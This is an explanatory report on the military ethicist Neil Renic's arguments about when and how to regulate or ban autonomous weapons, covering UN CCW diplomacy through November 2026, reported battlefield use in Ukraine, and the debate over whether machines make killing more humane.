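# Neil Renic on regulating or prohibiting autonomous weapons

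## Who is Neil Renic, and what are states being asked to decide?

Neil Renic is a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra who writes about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Renic thinks that governments should seek binding limits on such weapons early, that leaving machines to kill people is morally objectionable, and that having a person approve each strike is not enough of a safeguard. Renic first made the case for acting early in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), which argues that the best chance of control comes when a battle-ready weapon seems imminent. Renic developed much of the moral objection with Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London. Renic raises the doubt about human approval in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026), an article mainly about whether leaders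 should let AI advise them on going to war.

States have argued over autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. They have to decide whether to write new law and, if so, whether it should ban all of these weapons or only some.

### Career and writings

Renic did a doctorate at the University of Queensland from 2015 to 2018. The thesis was about whether soldiers keep their moral right to kill when their side can do so at little or no physical risk, and Renic's 2020 book, *Asymmetric Killing*, is on the same theme. Renic then moved to the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH). The IFSH profile describes a project on whether and how the timing of a weapon's legal regulation matters. Renic next held a research post at the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen, and is now a lecturer at UNSW while remaining a fellow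 at the Copenhagen centre. Renic also belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group of academics and technical experts founded in 2009.

Only a small part of Renic's output deals with governing autonomous weapons or military AI. The main texts, most of them from UNSW's *Select Publications*, are:

- 2019: "Autonomous Weapons Systems: When is the right time to regulate?", Renic alone.
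- 2022: *Negative Multiplicity*, a report with Marina Favaro forecasting how emerging technologies will affect international stability.
- 2023: "Crimes of Dispassion", with Elke Schwarz, on autonomous weapons and systematic killing.
- 2024: "Tragic reflection, political wisdom, and the future of algorithmic war", Renic alone, on AI in decisions to use force.
- 2024: "Beyond law: Reaffirming the centrality of ethics in war", with Schwarz.
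- 2025: "A matter of time: the role of timing in regulating military weapons", with Sarah Percy.
- 2025: "On the pitfalls of technophilic reason", with Schwarz, a reply to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller.
- 2026: "AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom", Renic alone.

The 2019 essay appeared on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. His author page there, ICRC's *Neil C. Renic*, also lists an essay on the value and danger of "shock" in regulating new technology. Opinio Juris' *Neil C. Renic*, his author page on an international law blog, lists three more posts. Schwarz co-wrote all three, and Jessica Dorsey, Ingvild Bode and Zena Assaad also co-wrote two of them. So Renic has written few texts alone about rules for these weapons, and he usually makes the more developed ethical argument with one co-author.

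### Autonomy and human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Renic defines it in nearly these words. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives the diplomats' working definition, which is close to Renic's: a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

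A crew might launch a drone over a stretch of front line to look for enemy radars. The drone circles for an hour until its sensors pick up a signal that matches the stored profile of an air-defence radar, then dives and explodes. The crew chose the area, the hour and the kind of target, but no one chose that particular radar or checked whether an ambulance was parked beside it.

If the drone sends back a picture and waits for someone to press a button, that person is a human in the loop. The drone no longer meets the definition, because a human intervenes before each attack. If instead the drone attacks unless a supervisor calls it off, the supervisor is a human on the loop. Both labels describe the person's place in the sequence, but not what the person knows about the target or how many seconds there are to think about it. For that reason, ICRAC called them "gross terms" and too simple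 to build rules on in a March 2019 statement to the diplomats in Geneva.

Meaningful human control is meant to be a better standard, though it is disputed. The core idea is that people must understand and influence each use of force enough to judge it and answer for it. ICRAC's 2019 statement offered three conditions as a starting point. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area for every attack and able to react if things have changed since the planning. Someone must take an active mental part in each attack, with time to consider the nature of the target, the need to strike it and the likely incidental harm. There must also be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. Renic reads "control" more broadly, at least where AI advises on going to war, to include the inclination to reason ethically as well as the capacity to override the machine.

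How demanding the standard is depends on when one measures control. If a person must judge every attack as it happens, it is hard to see how any autonomous weapon system could pass. Peter Asaro, who delivered ICRAC's 2019 statement, came close to that conclusion when he said that states that wanted genuine meaningful human control would not be using such weapons. If limits on area, duration and target type also count as control, the radar-hunting drone might pass. Two governments can therefore both endorse "human control" but mean quite different rules.

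### How the Geneva treaty works

States are debating this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon or hazard, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Any party may propose a new protocol, but a conference of the parties has to agree on the text. Each state then decides whether to join. A protocol enters into force after twenty states have consented to be bound by it, and it binds only the states that have consented.

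Several steps come before that. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all the parties despite its name, has spent years drafting possible elements of an instrument. It reports to the parties, who can issue a negotiating mandate at a Review Conference. Negotiators draft a protocol for adoption only after the parties issue that mandate.

At each of these stages the parties act by consensus, which means that nobody objects. All 128 parties must agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), an account of the Guardian's reporting. One government can therefore stop a text that the other 127 want. More often it can trade its consent for weaker wording, as happened in November 2026, when Russian objections reduced a proposed mandate for a binding treaty to one for an instrument that "may not carry any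 legal obligations". A state can already avoid being bound by a protocol by declining to join it, but the veto also lets it keep other states from making the rule for themselves within the CCW.

According to the same report, the parties to the CCW have passed no new law on weapons in thirty years. That is fair for laws on the weapons themselves, though the parties added a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

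### Three policies

The simplest proposal is to prohibit all states from developing or using autonomous weapon systems, including the radar-hunting drone. Stop Killer Robots, the largest campaign and a coalition of more than 270 organisations, asks in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" the weapons, which implies that some of them would remain lawful. Creutz (2026) therefore oversimplifies the present debate in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, by attributing the call for a pre-emptive ban to civil society organisations and the call for regulation to most states.

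The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its best-known version comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, not to be confused with ICRAC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. It would limit what the others can target and require human control and testing.

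ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how much of this had entered the GGE's draft by August 2026. The draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, and for testing in realistic and varied conditions. It did not ban targeting people, so the ICRC proposed adding a ban that would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty.

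The Red Cross gives three reasons for the ban. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine targeting people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It expects such weapons to spread into policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. And it fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. These are forecasts about use, and someone who expected much better sensors might dispute the first, but the other two don't depend on sensor quality.

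The Red Cross also wanted to restore a rule, dropped from earlier drafts, limiting the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that still classified the bus as a military target would strike a protected object. Our drone would meet this rule because an air-defence radar is a military object however it is being used.

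Many countries support some kind of binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 in favour by August, and its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the November conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year. But a government can want a binding instrument without accepting the Red Cross's ban on targeting people, so these numbers don't measure support for that ban.

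The remaining option is to rely on existing law. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Russia and the United States are the most powerful governments to argue that this is enough, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the diluted outcome in November to opposition from large arms producers such as these two. Turkey has taken a similar position. In the UN transcript of a GGE session, its delegate denies that the draft's references to human control create any standard beyond existing law or require constant direct control over a weapon, and rejects the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

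This argument has some force against a ban on unpredictable weapons. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the ICRC itself describes the draft's rule on uncontrollable effects as a way of putting that prohibition into practice. A treaty would make this existing duty more specific. The argument is weaker against a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. An enemy soldier who is neither wounded nor surrendering is a lawful target today, and no general rule of existing law requires a human to select that soldier. This ban would forbid something that states may now do, so the choice between the second and third options has the most practical effect here.

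### What ICRAC asks for, and whether Renic has signed it

ICRAC's fullest recent statement on autonomous weapons is its May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. ICRAC endorses the Red Cross's two-tier approach and calls for a treaty that would prohibit three overlapping classes of autonomous weapon: those whose operation or effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain; those that people cannot use with meaningful human control; and those designed to target human beings. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time, area and scale. ICRAC says codes of conduct and political declarations would not be enough.

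ICRAC wants a treaty much broader than anything under discussion in Geneva. The treaty would apply to police and border forces as well as armies, nuclear weapons as well as conventional ones, and systems that generate targets as well as those that fire. ICRAC doubts that a CCW protocol could cover the human rights questions or nuclear weapons, so it urges negotiations in the UN General Assembly, where all states have a seat. The Assembly also decides by vote, so a few objectors could not block a text there, though they could still refuse to join the treaty.

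The inclusion of target-generating software matters because decision-support systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, since they recommend targets or actions but leave the formal decision to a person. ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), on military AI more generally, warns that software can produce targets so quickly that human judgement becomes impossible or, in practice, meaningless. It concludes that militaries must not use AI in targeting insofar as AI-enabled targeting proves contrary to international law.

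ICRAC again addressed the weapons themselves at General Assembly consultations in May 2025. In ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), Asaro conceded that a lawyer might class foot soldiers, like tanks, as military objects by nature, but argued that machines should still never target them because people are not objects. ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) added that there are not yet reliable methods for verifying the AI in such weapons. ICRAC's own list of statements includes none addressed to the GGE after August 2019.

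Renic's name is on none of these statements or submissions. Asaro delivered the 2019 statement and both of the 2025 statements just described, and the two written submissions name no signatories. Schwarz is a vice-chair of ICRAC, while Renic holds no listed office. The mission statement on ICRAC's website is marked "Endorsed by all ICRAC members" and says that machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It calls on governments to begin discussing arms control and to consider, among other things, a ban on armed autonomous systems. The endorsement is therefore only weak evidence that Renic, as a member, favours a total ban, and it is no evidence of Renic's view on the detailed treaty ICRAC proposed in 2024.

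## When does Renic think autonomous weapons should be regulated, and has that moment passed?

Renic set out his view on timing under his own name in September 2019, on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, so it is clearer than his view of ICRAC's treaty. He advised acting just before autonomous weapons arrive. In the seven years since, more governments have become willing to negotiate as the weapons have got closer, but the governments whose consent they needed have not. Ukrainian investigators say that in July 2026 a Russian drone selected its own target and killed three people.

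### The Collingridge dilemma

The essay followed a GGE meeting in August 2019 that left many states and campaigners frustrated. Brazil's delegate spoke of a "narrow historical window of opportunity", and Chile's urged the others to act that day. Renic asks whether they were right to hurry, and starts from a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Governments can still control a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control has become slow and expensive. Suppose an army has bought ten thousand radar-hunting drones, trained crews to use them and rewritten its war plans around them. It now has much better evidence about how often the drones hit ambulances, but it also has much stronger reasons to keep them.

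Campaigners understood the second half of this dilemma well. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), for example, called for a pre-emptive ban. Renic thinks they had paid much less attention to the first half. In 2019 nobody could say with confidence how dangerous the weapons would be. Some critics thought the weapons inherently challenged the moral and legal standards of war, while supporters expected more precise attacks and fewer of the excesses that human soldiers commit. There was not even agreement on how much autonomy makes a weapon objectionable.

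If states regulate autonomous weapons early, their rules might not fit the weapons that engineers build, but waiting until the first armies to deploy them have benefited could set off a global arms race. Renic would rather risk regulating too early. He doesn't explicitly compare the two risks, but his reasoning seems to be that states can amend a clumsy rule more easily than they can persuade armies to disarm.

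A footnote in the essay mentions a possible way around the problem. Those who want rules based on human control would say that such rules don't depend on predicting the technology, because a requirement that a person judge each attack applies equally to a quadcopter and a submarine. This addresses the worry about ill-fitting rules but doesn't fully answer Collingridge. A government still needs some reason to think that losing human control would be bad enough to justify the rule, which was part of the disagreement.

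### The viability window and blinding lasers

Attempts to regulate a weapon can also come too early, because few governments will spend effort on banning something that seems decades away. Renic therefore looks for "the right kind of early", which he calls the viability window. It opens when states come to believe that the weapon is close to being manufactured and used, and closes when someone uses it in battle.

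In between, governments can picture that if they do nothing, one army will acquire the weapon, its rivals will rush to follow, and demand will spread. Renic calls this a "proliferation cascade" and thinks campaigners can use the fear of it. He expects the approaching threat to make states that already want a prohibition more determined and to win over some of the uncommitted ones.

Renic's evidence is the 1995 prohibition on blinding laser weapons, which he describes as one of the only successful pre-emptive bans in the history of arms control. For almost a decade, advocates had argued that lasers designed to blind soldiers might break the rule against causing unnecessary suffering, but states dismissed such weapons as "science fiction". By the early to mid-1990s, companies or governments were considering selling anti-personnel lasers. Renic argues that the prospect of sales helped the ban,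 because states that had assumed the problem was far off stopped being indifferent. He relies on a 1996 account by Louise Doswald-Beck in the Red Cross's journal.

Renic admits that the analogy with blinding lasers is imperfect, and he wants to take only the lesson about timing from it. The lasers stood apart from other weapons because they caused permanent blindness, a horrifying injury. An autonomous weapon system kills with the same explosives and bullets as other weapons, so it is hard to argue that it causes unnecessary suffering. The better legal objection is that it may fail to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, but that depends more on how well the machine works.

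Even that lesson rests on a single case, blinding lasers. They were a narrow category of weapon that armies could do without, whereas engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon. If states gave up the lasers mainly because they didn't much need them, the weapons' imminence may explain only when they agreed to do so.

The 1997 landmine treaty also complicates the argument. Governments banned anti-personnel mines after armies had laid them for decades, and campaigners could point to the people the mines had maimed. Collingridge's information problem had been solved, but only after people had suffered terribly. The case doesn't refute Renic, who says only that the window offers the best opportunity, but it does suggest that weapons can still be regulated after their first use.

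### What the essay recommends

Renic wanted campaigners and technical experts to work out a more detailed definition of autonomy that identifies which technologies are incompatible with the rules of war. He thought this would help decide when to regulate as well as what to regulate, because nobody can judge whether a weapon is imminent without specifying the weapon.

He also wanted ethical, legal and technical experts to forecast together when the weapons would arrive. They would ask how the technology was likely to develop, and whether support for a ban would peak when someone offered the weapons for sale, as it had with lasers, or only when people expected to see them in battle. Renic doubted that they would find firm answers, but a rough forecast would make the weapons less likely to reach the battlefield before regulators were ready.

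The essay's boldest claim is that a treaty would be worth having even without the United States and Russia, because it would "go a long way toward stigmatising" lethal autonomy in war. The laser ban does not support this claim, because states adopted it by consensus, as a protocol to the CCW, with no major power objecting.

Renic cautioned that imminence was no "silver bullet", that some states would probably oppose regulation however urgent it seemed, and that the military benefits might prove too great to resist. He also worried about the wider decline of arms control, which the Trump administration had just worsened by ending the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

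### Were the weapons already in service?

One objection is that armies had autonomous weapons long before 2019, so the moment before first use had already passed. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, Brian Cox, a retired US Army judge advocate, gives the example of C-RAM, a system that detects incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds and shoots them down. Its operators can choose a mode in which a person approves each shot, supervises, or isn't involved, so whether the system meets the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the mode. If weapons like this are lawful and work well, states have little reason to accept a rule that would take them away.

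Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and a member of ICRAC, offers a reply in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*. He writes that diplomats and experts in Geneva tacitly understood that they were mainly discussing future mobile weapons that could seek out, identify, track and attack targets on their own. A treaty could exempt defensive systems whose only purpose is to protect human life by hitting incoming munitions.

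That deals with C-RAM, but not with every older weapon. Israel's Harpy, a mobile attack drone that loiters over an area and dives on radars, has been in service since the 1990s. The best way to rescue Renic's argument is to accept that each kind of weapon has its own window. The window for radar-hunting drones closed decades ago, but the one for autonomous weapons that hunt people may still have been open in 2019. This fits Renic's call for a finer definition, though it amends the essay, in which Renic mostly writes as if the technology had one threshold to cross.

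### Useful weapons and absent powers

Another objection is that states don't give up weapons they expect to need. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer accepts that the military value of autonomy makes regulation hard, but thinks the strategic and ethical risks outweigh that value. Even if he is right, this may not persuade a general staff, because its own side gets the military benefit while everyone shares the risk of escalation.

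Cox thinks a treaty that left out the major powers would achieve little. Negotiators wouldn't have to persuade those powers, but they might end up with a treaty and no international consensus. He advises the United States, and other states that invest heavily in their armed forces, to resist negotiations outside the CCW, and he thinks it reasonable for them to pursue autonomous weapons that can target people as well as objects. The Lieber Institute article is therefore evidence for Renic's fear about military benefits, since Cox is telling governments to act on those benefits.

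In a September 2026 Asia Times article, Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, respond to a related argument from some academics, that states must have autonomous weapons because such weapons are inevitable. They say that an enemy's conduct doesn't release a state from its own duties under international humanitarian law. This is a good answer to someone who thinks Russian drones would excuse Ukrainian or American ones, but it doesn't show that a treaty would restrain Russia.

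Renic's answer is stigma, and the landmine treaty tests it better than the laser ban does. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did, and many destroyed their stockpiles. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Stigma seems to have worked much better on governments that didn't expect to need mines soon than on those that did. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also be worth having without the major powers, because it could restrain many other states, but it might fail with governments that expect to need the weapons soon.

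### Evidence of battlefield use

Claims that autonomous weapons have been used go back at least to Libya in 2020, where a UN panel of experts reported the deployment of Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed anyone while operating on its own.

The evidence from Ukraine is more detailed. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report based on findings by Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. Each contained a small Nvidia computer costing a few hundred dollars. The computer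 in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images and code that they said showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a site such as the petrol station, and that the drone then chose a target there, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with this experimental targeting system.

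These findings come from one side in the war. The reporters photographed wreckage from two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the one that killed the three civilians. Still, a drone with no antenna is hard to explain if someone was steering it. Even if the operator had selected the petrol station as the target and the machine chose only where to hit it, the drone would work much like the radar-hunting drone, which clearly falls within Renic's definition.

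According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, with no reported deaths. Until now, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen.

It is less clear how far this has spread. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, but seems to conflate autonomous weapons with unmanned ones, most of which people fly by remote control. In its report on the November talks, the Associated Press says more cautiously that activists describe use in some instances and that there has been no widespread rollout.

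### Diplomacy from 2019 to November 2026

For years the GGE produced little. In 2023 the parties to the CCW told it to draft elements of an instrument, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair developed a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

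The UN General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons. Asia Times reports 156 votes in favour of a resolution in November 2025, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 in 2026. The votes show widespread concern, but an increase of seven is too small to show that urgency is growing much, and a government gives up little by supporting a resolution that doesn't bind it.

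Pressure to regulate autonomous weapons rose in late summer 2026. On 25 August, a day after the New York Times published its report on Zaporizhzhia, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for binding rules. On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls the GGE's report from the same session heavily watered down. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement is partisan, but his account of the next round of talks is unusually detailed.

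That round was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

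A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Løvold describes how delegates weakened it. By Thursday evening they had bracketed its main terms as disputed, and some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", which Guterres had asked the delegates to do in a video message. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

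The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, with the GGE to report back in 2028. Switzerland's ambassador chaired the conference, and its foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The mandate goes beyond drafting possible elements, but the parties could fulfil it with voluntary guidelines. Schwarz called it a "damp squib" that throws doubt on whether the CCW is the right place to negotiate.

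### Did imminence produce the urgency Renic expected?

Renic returned to the question of timing in a 2025 article with Sarah Percy, but it predates the Zaporizhzhia strike and the Review Conference. The analysis below applies his 2019 argument to those events, and he might interpret them differently.

Part of Renic's prediction came true. He had expected some uncommitted states to change their position as autonomous weapons became imminent. Support for negotiating on the rolling text grew from 42 states to more than 70 in a year when both Russia and Ukraine were moving towards weapons that choose their own targets. But imminence may not have been the cause, since campaigners had been lobbying these governments for more than a decade and Guterres had set 2026 as a deadline for starting negotiations.

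But the governments that mattered most under a consensus rule did not share this urgency, and the approach of the weapons may have hardened some of their positions. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and in November the United States asked for five more years of talks. When a weapon is ready for battle, its danger becomes clearer to states that expect to face it, but so does its advantage to states that expect to own it. Renic allowed for this when he warned that the military benefits might win out, but his theory offers no way to predict which effect will be stronger. With blinding lasers, the main obstacle was indifference, which ended once the weapons were imminent, but in 2026 the main obstacle was opposition from states that were paying close attention.

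By Renic's definition, the moment for pre-emptive regulation has probably passed for drones that pick out objects such as fuel tanks, if the Ukrainian findings are right. There is less evidence about weapons that hunt people, so a ban on those might still be pre-emptive. Fear of a cascade also remains strong, because most armies don't yet have these weapons and the parts are cheap. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia but that buyers can get it through resale markets. States that want to use the fear of a cascade before 2028 would have to negotiate outside the CCW and accept a treaty without the major powers, which Renic thought would still be worth having.

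## Why does Renic reject the claim that autonomous weapons would make war more humane?

Renic's argument about timing assumes that autonomous weapons are worth restricting. Some defenders of the weapons disagree. They argue that the weapons would spare civilians whom frightened or angry soldiers now kill, so a treaty against them would lead to more deaths. Renic replies that some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised, and that autonomous weapons would make this kind of killing easier. He made this case jointly with Schwarz, in 2023 and again in their 2025 reply to Kevin Jon Heller, and it is not clear from either text which arguments are his own.

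### The case for machines that don't panic

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is one of the main proponents of the argument that autonomous weapons would make war more humane. Dawes (2022), in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, quotes a summary of this argument, which holds that engineers could program the machines never to break the laws of war, and that the machines would not get angry or scared or want revenge. Arkin would store the basic rules in the machine's long-term memory and let people change them only with two-key permission.

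Deane-Peter Baker, who wrote *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), defends the weapons on different grounds. He rejects the critics' claim that armies would be handing the decision to kill to a machine, because he thinks a weapon makes no decision and only carries out its users' intentions. A homing torpedo dropped by a helicopter crew goes after any submarine in range, and nobody has picked out a particular one. If that is acceptable, Baker sees no reason to object to an autonomous weapon merely because its user chose a class of targets.

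Heller (2023), who works at the Copenhagen centre where Renic is a fellow, draws on both arguments in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* and adds extensive psychological research on how badly people make decisions in combat. In one study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, anxiety almost doubled police officers' error rate when deciding whether to shoot, and they shot about one surrendering suspect in five. Army Rangers and Navy SEALs did worse on cognitive tests after simulated combat than people do when drunk.

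Heller doesn't expect training to fix these biases either, since the US Army and Canada's defence department have both studied ways to correct them and were pessimistic. He also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. By contrast, the people who program and activate an autonomous weapon make their choices before the battle, when they are rested and have time to think. Heller concludes that machines will eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than soldiers do. His evidence on soldiers is strong, but it doesn't show how many mistakes a machine would make in the same situations.

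### Cold violence and the body count

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept much of this. They agree that rage, fear and hatred have led soldiers to murder innocent people throughout history. But they argue that this is only half of the problem, because people also kill on the basis of calculation, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover called "cold violence".

They worry about systematic killing in its more intense forms, where classifying people, making calculations and eliminating targets efficiently replace judgement. They don't object to organisation as such. Armies have always used systems, and the laws of war are themselves a set of standard rules.

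The American war in Vietnam is a good example. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had been an executive at Ford and believed that enough data could make war rational and controllable. The body count became the key measure, on the assumption that more enemy dead meant the United States was winning. Soldiers therefore had a mandate to kill as many suspected enemies as possible. The category of "enemy" was crude, and anyone in a conical hat or the loose clothes Americans called "black pajamas" might fall into it. Wayne Smith, a US medic, later described the system as "a real incentivizing of death". Nobody properly counted the innocent dead, and estimates of all violent deaths, civilian and combatant, range from 1.1 million to 3.8 million.

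Renic and Schwarz call what happened to the victims "target degradation." Once an army sorts people into a fixed category, the differences between them stop mattering, including those that would show someone is innocent. A farmer in black clothes had little chance to show that he was a farmer.

This example is a problem for Heller, who counts it as an advantage that programmers and commanders would set an autonomous weapon's targets in calm conditions. McNamara's analysts also worked in calm conditions. If the Pentagon had sent perfectly accurate drones to kill everyone in loose black clothing, their accuracy would have made the slaughter worse. Dawes had made a similar point a year earlier. He wrote that decades of research on perpetrators suggest atrocities depend more on the system around soldiers than on their personalities, so replacing the soldiers with machines leaves the main cause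 in place.

But the example is also awkward for Renic and Schwarz, because having people pull the triggers did not stop the killing in Vietnam. A government could in principle give a machine a much narrower definition of the enemy than American troops used. Vietnam is better evidence that bad definitions of the enemy and bad incentives are dangerous than that autonomy is. Renic and Schwarz partly allow for this when they say that systematic killing is older than the technology, which only accelerates it.

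### Kelman's three processes

Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part in such killing. In a 1973 article on massacres, Kelman accepted that hatred of the victims plays a part but thought it more useful to ask what weakens people's usual inhibitions against violence. He identified authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Renic and Schwarz use the term "agent degradation" for the combined effect of these processes on those who kill, and they find a counterpart to each process in autonomous weapons.

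Suppose a successor to the radar-hunting drone hunted people, and a supervisor had ten seconds to call off each attack. In Kelman's account, authorization happens when someone in authority orders or tacitly approves violence, so that subordinates no longer feel they have to judge it for themselves. The drone's supervisor may have no such order for a particular attack, but the machine has processed more data than any person could, its workings are obscure, and it is supposed to be better at the task than people are. Psychologists have documented "automation bias", a tendency to trust a computer's output too much, and Renic and Schwarz think it would give the machine an authority that even senior officers would find hard to challenge.

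Routinization breaks killing into repetitive tasks, so people have to make fewer decisions and attend to the details of the job instead of its purpose. With the drone, one team labels the training images, another sets the confidence level at which it attacks, a commander picks the area, and the supervisor watches a screen. Each can do the job well without asking whether a particular man should die. Renic and Schwarz think that moral reasoning in war often begins with doubt about who someone is, and that a system designed to turn doubt into a score leaves less room for that reasoning.

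Dehumanization deprives victims of their standing as people, so moral rules no longer seem to cover them. The drone's software receives an image as an array of numbers and returns a probability that it shows an enemy. A man may die because of a statistical resemblance that has little to do with what he has done or intends to do. Kelman thought the process also dehumanizes the killers, who stop acting on their own values. Renic and Schwarz expect the same to happen to operators and to the people who set the parameters for killing.

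Automation bias is well supported, and Heller himself accepts that a vast amount of research confirms it. Renic and Schwarz also infer from history and psychology that armies using these weapons would become less restrained, but they don't test this claim. It is most convincing when a person supervises the weapon, because that person has inhibitions that could weaken. If nobody watches the attack, the claim has to be about commanders and programmers, who are further from the killing and may never have felt much inhibition about it.

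Later writers have extended the argument. Gökhan Güneysu of Anadolu University worries about "moral deskilling" because soldiers learn military virtues through practice and may gradually lose them as machines take over the work. Writing alone in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz is gloomier than in the joint article and argues that ethics has already "taken a leave of absence" in militaries saturated with AI.

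In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) also uses Kelman to argue that killing with autonomous weapons is "not different from" the mass murders of the Nazi bureaucracy. Renic and Schwarz reject that conclusion. They treat Nazi Germany as the extreme end of a spectrum that starts with harmless military routine, and they write that the violence of autonomous weapons is "neither genocide nor ethnic cleansing" and not morally close to either. They are right, because similar procedures can serve very different ends. The Nazis set out to exterminate people who posed no military threat, while an army could limit its use of autonomous weapons to enemy soldiers.

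### Why the harm to dignity isn't in the wound

Many critics say that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Renic and Schwarz locate this harm in the targeting process, because they accept the objection that a missile tears a body apart in the same way whether a pilot or an algorithm chose the target. In their view, people are entitled not to be hunted by a system that cannot properly assess and weigh their moral worth.

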